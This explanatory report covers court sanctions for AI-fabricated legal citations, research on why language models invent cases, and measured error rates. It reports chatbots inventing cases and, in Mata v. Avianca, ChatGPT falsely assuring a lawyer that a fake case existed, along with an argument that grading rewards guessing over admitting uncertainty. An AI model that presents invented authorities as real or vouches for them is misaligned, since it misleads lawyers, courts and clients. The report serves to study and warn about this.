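# Court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations in legal filings

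## What a fabricated citation is and what was reported in April 2026

Since 2023, courts in many countries have caught lawyers filing documents that cite cases no court ever decided. Typically the lawyer had asked an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT for supporting cases and copied the answer without looking the cases up. Many judges have responded with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case and range from a reprimand or fine to dismissal of the claim. American courts have written most of the decisions on the subject, but the courts of England and Wales face the same problem.

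### How citations work

Much of English and American law consists of earlier court decisions. Under the doctrine of precedent, a decision binds lower courts and usually courts of equal standing, as the Oxford Law Faculty explains in *Law Reports*. American courts follow a version of the same doctrine. A judge deciding whether an injured passenger sued too late will therefore want to know how other judges have applied the same time limit.

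Lawyers find those decisions and present them in written arguments, which American lawyers call briefs. A statute or earlier decision that a lawyer cites to support a statement of law is called an authority. Judges cannot search all the case law in every dispute, so they depend on lawyers for each side to describe authorities accurately, even though those lawyers want opposite results. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the English High Court, repeated a colleague's statement that justice cannot be administered unless judges can trust "without question" that the lawyers before them are honest and make only arguments they can properly support.

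A citation makes that trust checkable. It shows the reader where to find the authority and, by identifying the court and the date, how much weight the authority carries, according to a guide from the Claremont Colleges Library. Dingledy (2024), in *How to Find a Case with the Citation*, takes as an American example the 1954 Supreme Court decision against racial segregation in schools:

*Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)

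The names are those of the parties. The decision begins on page 483 of volume 347 of United States Reports, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. Other courts' decisions appear in other series, each with its own abbreviation. For instance, "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which covers the federal courts of appeals. A reader can look the case up by typing "347 U.S. 483" into a free site such as Google Scholar or CourtListener, or into Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases.

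English courts have used a different system since January 2001. The court gives each judgment its own number, a "neutral citation", which identifies the judgment itself and does not depend on any printed book. The standard illustration, which the Inner Temple Library reproduces in *Neutral citations*, is an imaginary one:

*Smith v Jones* [2001] EWCA Civ 10 at [30]

This means paragraph 30 of the tenth numbered judgment of 2001 from the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. A reader can search for the number for free on Find Case Law, a public service. The National Archives describe how it works in *Search and browse*.

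### Fabricated and misattributed citations

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, including an invented quotation from a real case. A misattributed citation refers to a real case that does not say what the filing claims. Filings often contain both. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026), a federal appeals court found that two lawyers had cited non-existent cases and also cited real ones for points those cases never discussed.

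Some fabricated citations can go unnoticed in a careless search. In *Ayinde*, a barrister arguing that a London council had to house a homeless man cited *R (on the application of El Gendi) v Camden LBC* [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No case of that name exists, but the number belongs to a real judgment about a charity's liability for business rates. Anyone who searched for the number would have had to compare the names or read a few lines to see that something was wrong. Misattributed citations are even harder to catch because the name, number and court all match. The reader has to read the judgment to check whether it supports the point.

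AI researchers use the word "hallucination" for false content that a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, presents as fact. Both types of bad citation can start as hallucinations.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case was heard in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, an international air travel treaty with a two-year limit on claims. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and they needed legal authority to support that argument.

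Steven Schwartz, a litigator with about 30 years' experience, did the research. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion of 22 June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy stopped the time limit. ChatGPT asserted that it did, without citing a case. Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", among other requests, and in Castel's words "the chatbot complied by making them up".

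Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and submitted it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, named seven, and said the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing.

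The court ran its own search and also could not find several of the cases. In April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. He got extra time by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore an affidavit, drafted by Schwartz, that attached text for eight of the nine decisions. ChatGPT had fabricated six of the eight. LoDuca said he had been unable to locate the ninth, which also did not exist as cited.

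One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It had a docket number and listed a panel of three real judges, although one belongs to a different appeals court. The text referred to a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched to a passenger called Anish Varghese who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Its Federal Reporter citation belongs to an unrelated case. It also cited other decisions, some non-existent and others real but irrelevant, including one about sanctions against lawyers. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent.

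Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* before the April affidavit, failed to find it, and did not tell the court. He testified that he could not believe the chatbot would invent a case. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He first offered the court this exchange as evidence that the chatbot had misled him, but later said the exchange had confirmed his growing suspicions.

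On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a lawyer to explain why he or she should not be sanctioned. The first admission came three weeks later. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and much of his reasoning concerned what they did after the filing. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca questioned the cases or when the court asked for copies. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to send his opinion to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision. The court dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

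Castel kept the penalty small because the rule he applied limits a sanction to what is enough to deter the offender and others in a similar position. He considered the heavy publicity, accepted that the lawyers' remorse was sincere, and decided that $5,000 was enough.

Castel was also concerned about harm beyond the case. The other side spends money exposing the fakes, the client may lose arguments that real cases would have supported, and a later litigant may pretend to doubt a genuine ruling. His own opinion soon led to a problem outside the case. He had attached the text of *Varghese* as an appendix, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the text into their databases anyway, with links from the citations inside it, and took several days to remove it, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

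### The NPR report of 3 April 2026

Almost three years after *Mata*, the American public broadcaster NPR reported on the growing number of such filings in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (Kaste, 2026). Its figures came from Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who keeps a worldwide database of court decisions on these filings. He had counted more than 1,200 decisions, about 800 of them from American courts, and said the rate was still increasing. On one recent day, he had logged ten cases from ten different courts.

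Other snapshots of the same database fit that account. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI (2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, whether or not the court penalized anyone. Kaste described the database more narrowly, as a tally of courts sanctioning people. Many entries record only a warning or no penalty, and many concern self-represented litigants, so the number of lawyers whom courts have punished is well below 1,200.

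Penalties were also rising. Kaste's best-known example from 2025 was a fine of $3,000 each for the lawyers of Mike Lindell, chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. State supreme courts had also begun to face the problem. In February, Nebraska's supreme court questioned an Omaha lawyer, Greg Lake, about a brief that cited fictitious cases. Lake denied using AI and said he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for professional discipline. Georgia's supreme court held a similar hearing in March over a prosecutor's work.

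Kaste wrote that the Lindell fines did not seem to have had much effect as a warning to other lawyers. Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington School of Law, told him she was surprised that lawyers were still filing fabricated citations after so much news coverage. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had likewise written that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite press stories and professional training.

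The rising count is good evidence that fines have not stopped the filings, but it is weaker evidence that fines have no effect. Lawyers' use of AI spread over the same period, and no database counts the lawyers who read about a fine and then check every citation.

### Who answers for the filing

Courts have punished fabricated citations under existing law. US federal courts mainly use Rule 11, under which a signature certifies that the signer has reasonably checked the filing's legal claims. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but LoDuca broke the rule by signing a document without reading the authorities it cited.

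English lawyers have the same duty, chiefly under their professional codes of conduct. Sharp held that a lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database or the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on research that someone else did with AI. She compared it to a lawyer's ordinary responsibility for a trainee's work.

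A court therefore need not establish where a false citation came from. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges in *Whiting* sanctioned both lawyers without expressly finding that either had used AI. The lawyers should have read and verified every citation, however it was generated. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the same court repeating in April 2026 that the duty to verify applies whatever tools a lawyer uses.

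Wale told Kaste that she saw no consensus on AI ethics beyond the need to make sure a filing is correct. Some courts also require lawyers to label work they produced with AI. Joe Patrice, a former lawyer who is senior editor of the legal news site Above the Law, expects such labels to become useless once AI is part of nearly every program a lawyer uses. There is also a dispute over whether a tool's maker might share the blame. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over frivolous legal actions by a woman who, the insurer says, had taken bad legal advice from the chatbot. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit.

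In 2023, Schwartz could at least plead that he had not known a chatbot could invent a case. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping at the time that the story would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, and called that assumption naive. Lawyers continue to file fabricated citations, even though looking up a citation takes a minute or two and often costs nothing, and failing to do it had cost one lawyer more than $100,000 by the spring of 2026.

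## How language models produce false citations, and how often

A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece based on the question and everything written so far, then selecting one of the likelier ones. Training produces a very large set of numbers tuned for this prediction, not a library of documents, so a model without a search tool cannot look up a case.

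### Why the invented citations look right

American citations have a fixed form. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give this specimen:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The second page number, 767, marks the passage the lawyer relies on, and "10th Cir." means the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit. Citations like this follow a predictable pattern: two surnames separated by "v.", a number, an abbreviation from a short list, one or two more numbers, and a court and year in parentheses. A model that has processed many thousands of citations reproduces this pattern almost without fail.

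The numbers 997 and 762 can't be inferred from the names Aves and Shah, because they depend only on where the publisher printed the decision. A model can supply them reliably only if that citation appeared often enough in its training text. Otherwise it produces whichever other number is likeliest, and the false citation looks just as convincing as the real one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction more generally, between information that follows patterns, such as spelling, and information that doesn't, such as birthdays. Models seldom misspell because they can learn the patterns. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

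They also prove that a model trained only to predict text must make some errors of this kind, even if every statement in its training text is true. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model takes the quiz by marking a statement true whenever it assigns that statement more than a set probability. Its error rate when writing freely then has a floor:

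error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model assigns to all the statements it classifies as true and their probability in the training text, and it is normally small after the first phase of training. When both terms are small, a model that cannot separate true statements from false ones in the quiz will often generate false ones.

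For facts without a pattern, a model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result and gave the $5,000 fine in *Mata* as an example of the harm. The volume and page numbers in case citations seem to be facts of the same sort. Landmark decisions appear in many documents, but a great many others appear in only a few. Consistent with this, Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* reports that models did better on prominent cases, particularly those of the Supreme Court, and struggled with the local law that often matters in lower courts.

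A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know", and companies train their models further after the first phase, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this later training falls short because of how developers grade models. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. This part is an argument about incentives, not a theorem, but it fits what happened to Steven Schwartz, who asked ChatGPT for more cases and received invented ones.

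Asking a language model about obscure things seems to be riskier than asking about things that don't exist. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about others that the researchers had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up. Fan and colleagues suspect that a little-known item appears in the training text just enough for a model to attempt a guess. Much legal research concerns similarly little-known decisions.

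The same process can produce a quotation, a summary or a whole judgment. The best-known fake case in *Mata*, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, has a name that resembles that of a real 2008 case, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. The UNC Law Library notes that the two are unrelated. It is impossible to tell from outside the model whether the real name contributed to the false one, but a model that recombines familiar pieces would produce names like that.

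### Five kinds of false citation

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University sorted the errors that courts had found in filings into five kinds. The examples below come from real filings, except for the wrong-page example, which the researchers constructed as an illustration. A "holding" is the point that a court decided.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The citation leads to no decision | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
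| Mismatched name | The name and the number belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as 2019 WL 1396975, the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point | "830 F.3d at 511" in place of "830 F.3d at 514" |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff in Colorado attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* the words "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct" |
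| Misstated holding | The case is real but does not support the claim | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the exact content and origin of a defamatory statement, a point the decision does not address |

One citation can have several of these faults at once. Non-existent cases and misquotations count as fabricated citations, and misstated holdings as misattributed ones. A mismatched name is usually a fabrication too, because no case has both that name and that number, as with *El Gendi* in the English *Ayinde* case. According to the UNC Law Library, Lexis has been preparing warnings for its own database that use almost the same list of faults, but leave out the wrong page.

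A wrong page number in a citation is weak evidence that anyone used AI. In appellate briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues came across more than ten errors that people had made without AI, including a page number off by one and "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

### The Princeton experiment

To measure how often models invent cases, Liu and colleagues took real filings in which courts had found false citations and wrote the kind of prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. It includes details of her finances and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The researchers gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

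The researchers counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the citation number. For example, they counted "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" as false because that page belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. They did not check quotations, page references within a decision, or holdings, so the results are a lower bound on all false citations.

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

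Newer models also cited more cases in each document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, while the median was 105 for the GPT-4o model that cited the widest range of cases. Less famous cases take longer to check and are more often missing from free databases, so a lawyer may face more work even when the error rate drops. However, obscurity does not explain the rise in the error rate, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and invented the fewest.

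The experiment refutes the assumption that each new release would lower the rate of false citations until the problem disappeared, but it doesn't show that newer models in general are getting worse. All eight models came from OpenAI, and each was the default for free ChatGPT users. A lawyer with a subscription might have had a better one. The prompts imitate filings that contained false citations, so the tasks may be harder than ordinary legal work. The series stops in late 2025, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.

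### What searching first changes

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database for documents relevant to a question, then gives both the documents and the question to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. A model asked what year *Brown v. Board of Education* was decided would, on its own, rely on what it learned in training, but with retrieval the software finds the case record and the model only has to copy the date.

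Giving the model retrieved documents works well for names and numbers, because the correct ones are in the text. It helps much less with holdings. Most search systems rank documents by how closely their wording resembles the question, but a decision with similar wording may not be legally relevant. It may come from another state, or a higher court may have overruled it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining the unrelated term "moral turpitude". In another answer, it described a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

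A model can still misstate a case after finding the right document. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. Models can also present one side's argument as the court's conclusion, since a judgment contains both.

Sometimes both steps fail, and an answer can be false even when every link in it works. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real but obscure decision, credited it to Wilgarten, and then described the case as an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis. A third judge had written the cited decision.

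Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give an example that would mislead even a careful reader. Someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal appeal rule sets a 30-day limit, and an answer that cites it would pass most checks. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

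Models that read sources more accurately narrow this gap but do not eliminate it. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) created 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. Some were accurate, some contradicted the decision, and some added a detail that was not in it. They gave seven models the full text of each decision and asked whether it supported the claim. The strongest models were right up to 97% of the time. Models had more trouble noticing missing support than spotting a contradiction, and did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited.

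### Error rates in commercial legal research tools

The most widely quoted figures for software made for lawyers come from Magesh and colleagues, who tested three products on 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. They published the questions and study plan in advance so that they could not later select questions that made the tools look bad. Earlier work had found general-purpose models wrong on 58% to 82% of legal queries, and the companies were promoting retrieval as the solution, with LexisNexis advertising "hallucination-free" linked citations.

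Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading answers to about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only in-house articles about legal practice, gave an incomplete answer or no answer to more than 60%.

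The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's false answers, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a mistake.

These percentages are not comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1 because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, not single citations. An answer failed if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so it could fail even if every case it cited was real. The researchers also deliberately chose hard questions, including some with a false premise, and said that their figures do not estimate how often the tools go wrong in everyday use.

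The 17% to 33% range applies to 2024, and the products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The study did show that connecting a tool to a real legal database does not make its answers reliable, and courts still encounter the problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on unchecked statements of law from one of Westlaw's AI tools.

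### Tests published in 2026

Together, the newer tests suggest that the best models now rarely invent an authority and that misattribution is the larger problem. However, none of the tests repeats the Princeton experiment with a 2026 model drafting an American brief.

Fan and colleagues asked models from late 2025 legal questions, each with two follow-ups, and required a source for every factual claim. Another model then fetched the sources, and a claim failed if its source did not exist or did not support it. The failure rate for legal claims from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 44.8% without web search and 33.0% with it. Search did not improve the rate for GPT-5.2 in its slower "thinking" mode, which was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

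Unsupported content was far more common than bad references in every subject the researchers tested. On questions about scientific papers, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims whose content the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Retrieval would probably show the same pattern in law.

Two studies of statutes found low rates of invented citations, although some models did worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations from 15 models. Only 1.6% referred to a provision that did not exist, but 45.2% referred to a real one that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 cited correctly 90.3% of the time and the weakest model 23.1%. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the best models almost never invented a citation, even when working from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash did so 14.9%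 of the time, and a version with extra legal training did so 11.1% of the time. When the models had a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates of invented citations at or near zero. The models that still invented sections rarely or never used the tool. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, so these low rates may not carry over to case law.

Demir tested whether models guess when the right answer is missing. He took passages from American judgments in which a court cites a case and sums up its holding, removed the summary, and asked models to pick the right one from a list that included "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he had replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct. On those passages, six text-writing models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, chose a wrong holding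 between 38% and 86% of the time. Gemini did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. He ran all of them with little or no reasoning before the answer, so the results are more representative of inexpensive tools than of the strongest models. The models were far better at recognizing a correct holding than at noticing that none was listed. When the right answer was always on the list, Gemini picked it 88% of the time.

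### The risk in a brief with 30 citations

A low rate per citation can still spoil a large share of documents. Suppose that each citation in an unchecked draft has the same probability p of being false, and that the errors are independent, so that one false citation does not make another more or less likely. The chance that a single citation is sound is 1−p, and the chance that all 30 are sound is (1−p) multiplied by itself 30 times. The chance of at least one false citation is therefore

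1 − (1−p)^30

At the 1.23% rate of false citations that Liu and colleagues measured in mid-2024, a draft with 30 citations has about a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation, assuming errors are independent. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, the chance is about 87%, and the average draft would contain about two false citations. With 60 citations, even the lower rate gives a 52% chance of at least one.

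Errors are probably not independent, so false citations are concentrated in some drafts while others have none. Models do worse on some areas of local law than on well-covered subjects, and a model may or may not have run a search. Mistakes also carry over within a conversation. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones.

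If, as an extreme case, all the errors fell in one draft out of five, an average rate of 6.57% would mean that a third of the citations in those drafts were false, about ten in each. The chance that a given draft contains a false citation would drop from 87% to 20%. At an average rate of 1.23%, it would drop from 31% to 17%. The two models would then produce similar shares of affected drafts, but each affected draft would contain roughly ten false citations at the higher rate and two at the lower.

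Real drafts probably fall between these extremes, so 31% and 87% are closer to upper limits than to forecasts for these two rates. Clustering also means that several sound citations in a row are some evidence, though not proof, that a draft is clean, while a single false one is a strong reason to distrust the rest. Neither percentage includes misquotations or misstated holdings, so a draft in which all 30 cases exist may still misdescribe some of them.

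## How false citations get past lawyers and who finds them

In most law offices, the person who does the research, the lawyer who writes the argument and the lawyer who signs it can each catch a false citation by looking it up before filing. False citations often reach a court because each of them relied on one of the others or on the software.

### From research to filing

In July 2025 Tae Sture, the plaintiff's lawyer in a federal case in Indianapolis, had three days to answer a motion. He asked his paralegal, a former lawyer, to draft the brief, and filed it at 11 p.m. on the last day without reviewing it carefully. The brief cited two cases that do not exist. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge noted that Sture had known about the dispute for about three weeks. He also subscribed to Lexis, where he could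 have checked the citations in a few minutes.

Sture said the paralegal had told him that she used the research product Fastcase and no generative AI. The judge still thought AI was the most logical explanation but, like the judges in *Whiting*, did not need to decide the point. Many office rules tell lawyers to check AI output, but such rules are little help to a lawyer who doesn't know which parts of a draft came from AI.

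Experienced lawyers also file false citations when they rush. In 2025 a lawyer with about 40 years in practice admitted to the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina that he had filed AI-generated citations without checking them. He blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology.

Sometimes the client supplies the research, as in the English case *Al-Haroun*. Other clients press their lawyers to use AI. At a sanctions hearing in June 2026, a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to push back because the technology "aims to please" and can misstate the law, according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*.

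A lawyer can also pick up AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Google often places an AI answer above its ordinary search results, and lawyers in English courts have pointed to such answers as a possible source of false citations. Software made for lawyers now has similar features, and lawyers may think they don't need to check its output because it is connected to a trusted database. *AI will hallucinate* (Letts, 2026) describes a 2025 brief containing fabricated citations, which lawyers from two American firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. The special master, appointed by the court to handle part of the case, threw out the brief and ordered the firms to pay $31,100 of the other side's costs.

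### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite New York firm that advises OpenAI, had far more safeguards than a solo lawyer in a hurry. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for liquidators appointed by a court in the British Virgin Islands. The liquidators were in charge of Prince Global Holdings and related companies, part of a Cambodian conglomerate that US prosecutors accuse of running forced-labor compounds for online fraud. They wanted the American court to recognize the foreign proceedings under Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code. In the meantime, they asked for protection of the companies' US assets and power to demand documents, some of it *ex parte* (without first notifying the other side).

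The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, which opposed the motion on behalf of 25 of the companies, found the errors. According to Legal Cheek (2026), the firm told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge, learned of the problem on the evening of Thursday 16 April. On Saturday he wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al*, 2026). He admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations, apologized and took responsibility. He said he had phoned Boies Schiller to thank them and apologize. The firm had rechecked everything it had filed in the case, and he attached a list of corrections.

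Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 items on the list. Many only change a page number, some correct ordinary human errors in other documents, and others replace quotations. The motion had quoted one decision as saying that the defendants "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version quotes only a "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or hidden.

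Another correction concerned the liquidators' request itself. The motion had stated that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code permits relief "on an ex parte basis". The opposing companies objected that the Code does not say this, as Glenn recorded in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, and Sullivan & Cromwell deleted the claim. If Glenn had granted the *ex parte* request before hearing from those companies, he would have had to notice the mistake himself.

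The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training included a warning about invented citations, an account of what had happened to other lawyers who filed them, and the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required an independent check of every citation that came from an AI program. The firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations from any source.

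Dietderich wrote that the firm's AI policies had not been followed, and that the citation review had then missed both the AI errors and other errors that seemed to be manual. He did not name the AI tool or explain why the review failed. Joe Patrice of Above the Law suggested that such reviews fail because, as AI takes over more steps, people join the work later, see something that looks finished and edit it less severely. He acknowledged that he did not know how much of the work at Sullivan & Cromwell was automated. He recommends the traditional method, in which a junior lawyer prints out every case and checks the brief line by line, and a more senior lawyer then does the same.

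The episode rules out ignorance as the only cause of false citations. It doesn't prove that policies are useless, because nobody outside a firm hears about the false citations its reviewers remove in time. Another prominent firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, apologized later, in July 2026, to Delaware's Court of Chancery for AI errors in a filing and asked it not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

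On 22 April, Glenn let the liquidators start gathering information, as Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026) reports, and he published his reasons the next day. He granted the corrected motion without mentioning the AI errors or imposing a sanction. He relied on *Soundview Elite*, a real decision that the original motion had cited with the wrong volume, page and year. Sullivan & Cromwell still represented the liquidators when he later recognized the foreign proceedings, according to the *Memorandum Opinion Recognizing the BVI Proceedings as Foreign Main Proceedings* from the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York. It is unclear how much the firm's quick and detailed correction helped it, since Glenn did not discuss the correction.

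### Both sides in Aberdeen, Mississippi

Boies Schiller had a strong reason to read the motion closely and the resources to do it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the federal court for northern Mississippi, the lawyers on both sides filed fabricated citations, and neither side noticed the other's.

In November 2025 the city asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Its supporting brief cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, which does not exist. Tom Withers's lawyers filed a response that did not point out the fake case and cited two more. A second city brief, about fees, cited another three. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered all six when she tried to look them up. The *Sanctions Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi records that all four lawyers first learned from her order to show cause that their own filings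 cited fake cases.

On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer acted as local counsel. An out-of-state lawyer can get permission to appear in a single case (admission *pro hac vice*), but Aycock's court requires a local lawyer to join the case and remain responsible for how it is conducted.

Kathleen Wilson, a solo lawyer from Louisiana who represented Withers, had used a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. Her firm had no AI policy. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, a partner in a Texas firm who represented the city, had used research software built for the firm. She first told the court that the software covered the states where the firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock expressed concern, Williams said it was supposed to cover the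 region. Her firm had a policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output, but she had ignored it.

Neither local lawyer knew that AI was involved. Shauncey Ridgeway discussed the substance of Wilson's drafts with her but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton had previously let Williams add his signature to documents he had not read, and she added it to these briefs without sending them to him. He did not read them when the court's electronic system notified him of the filings. Aycock wrote that the case was a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

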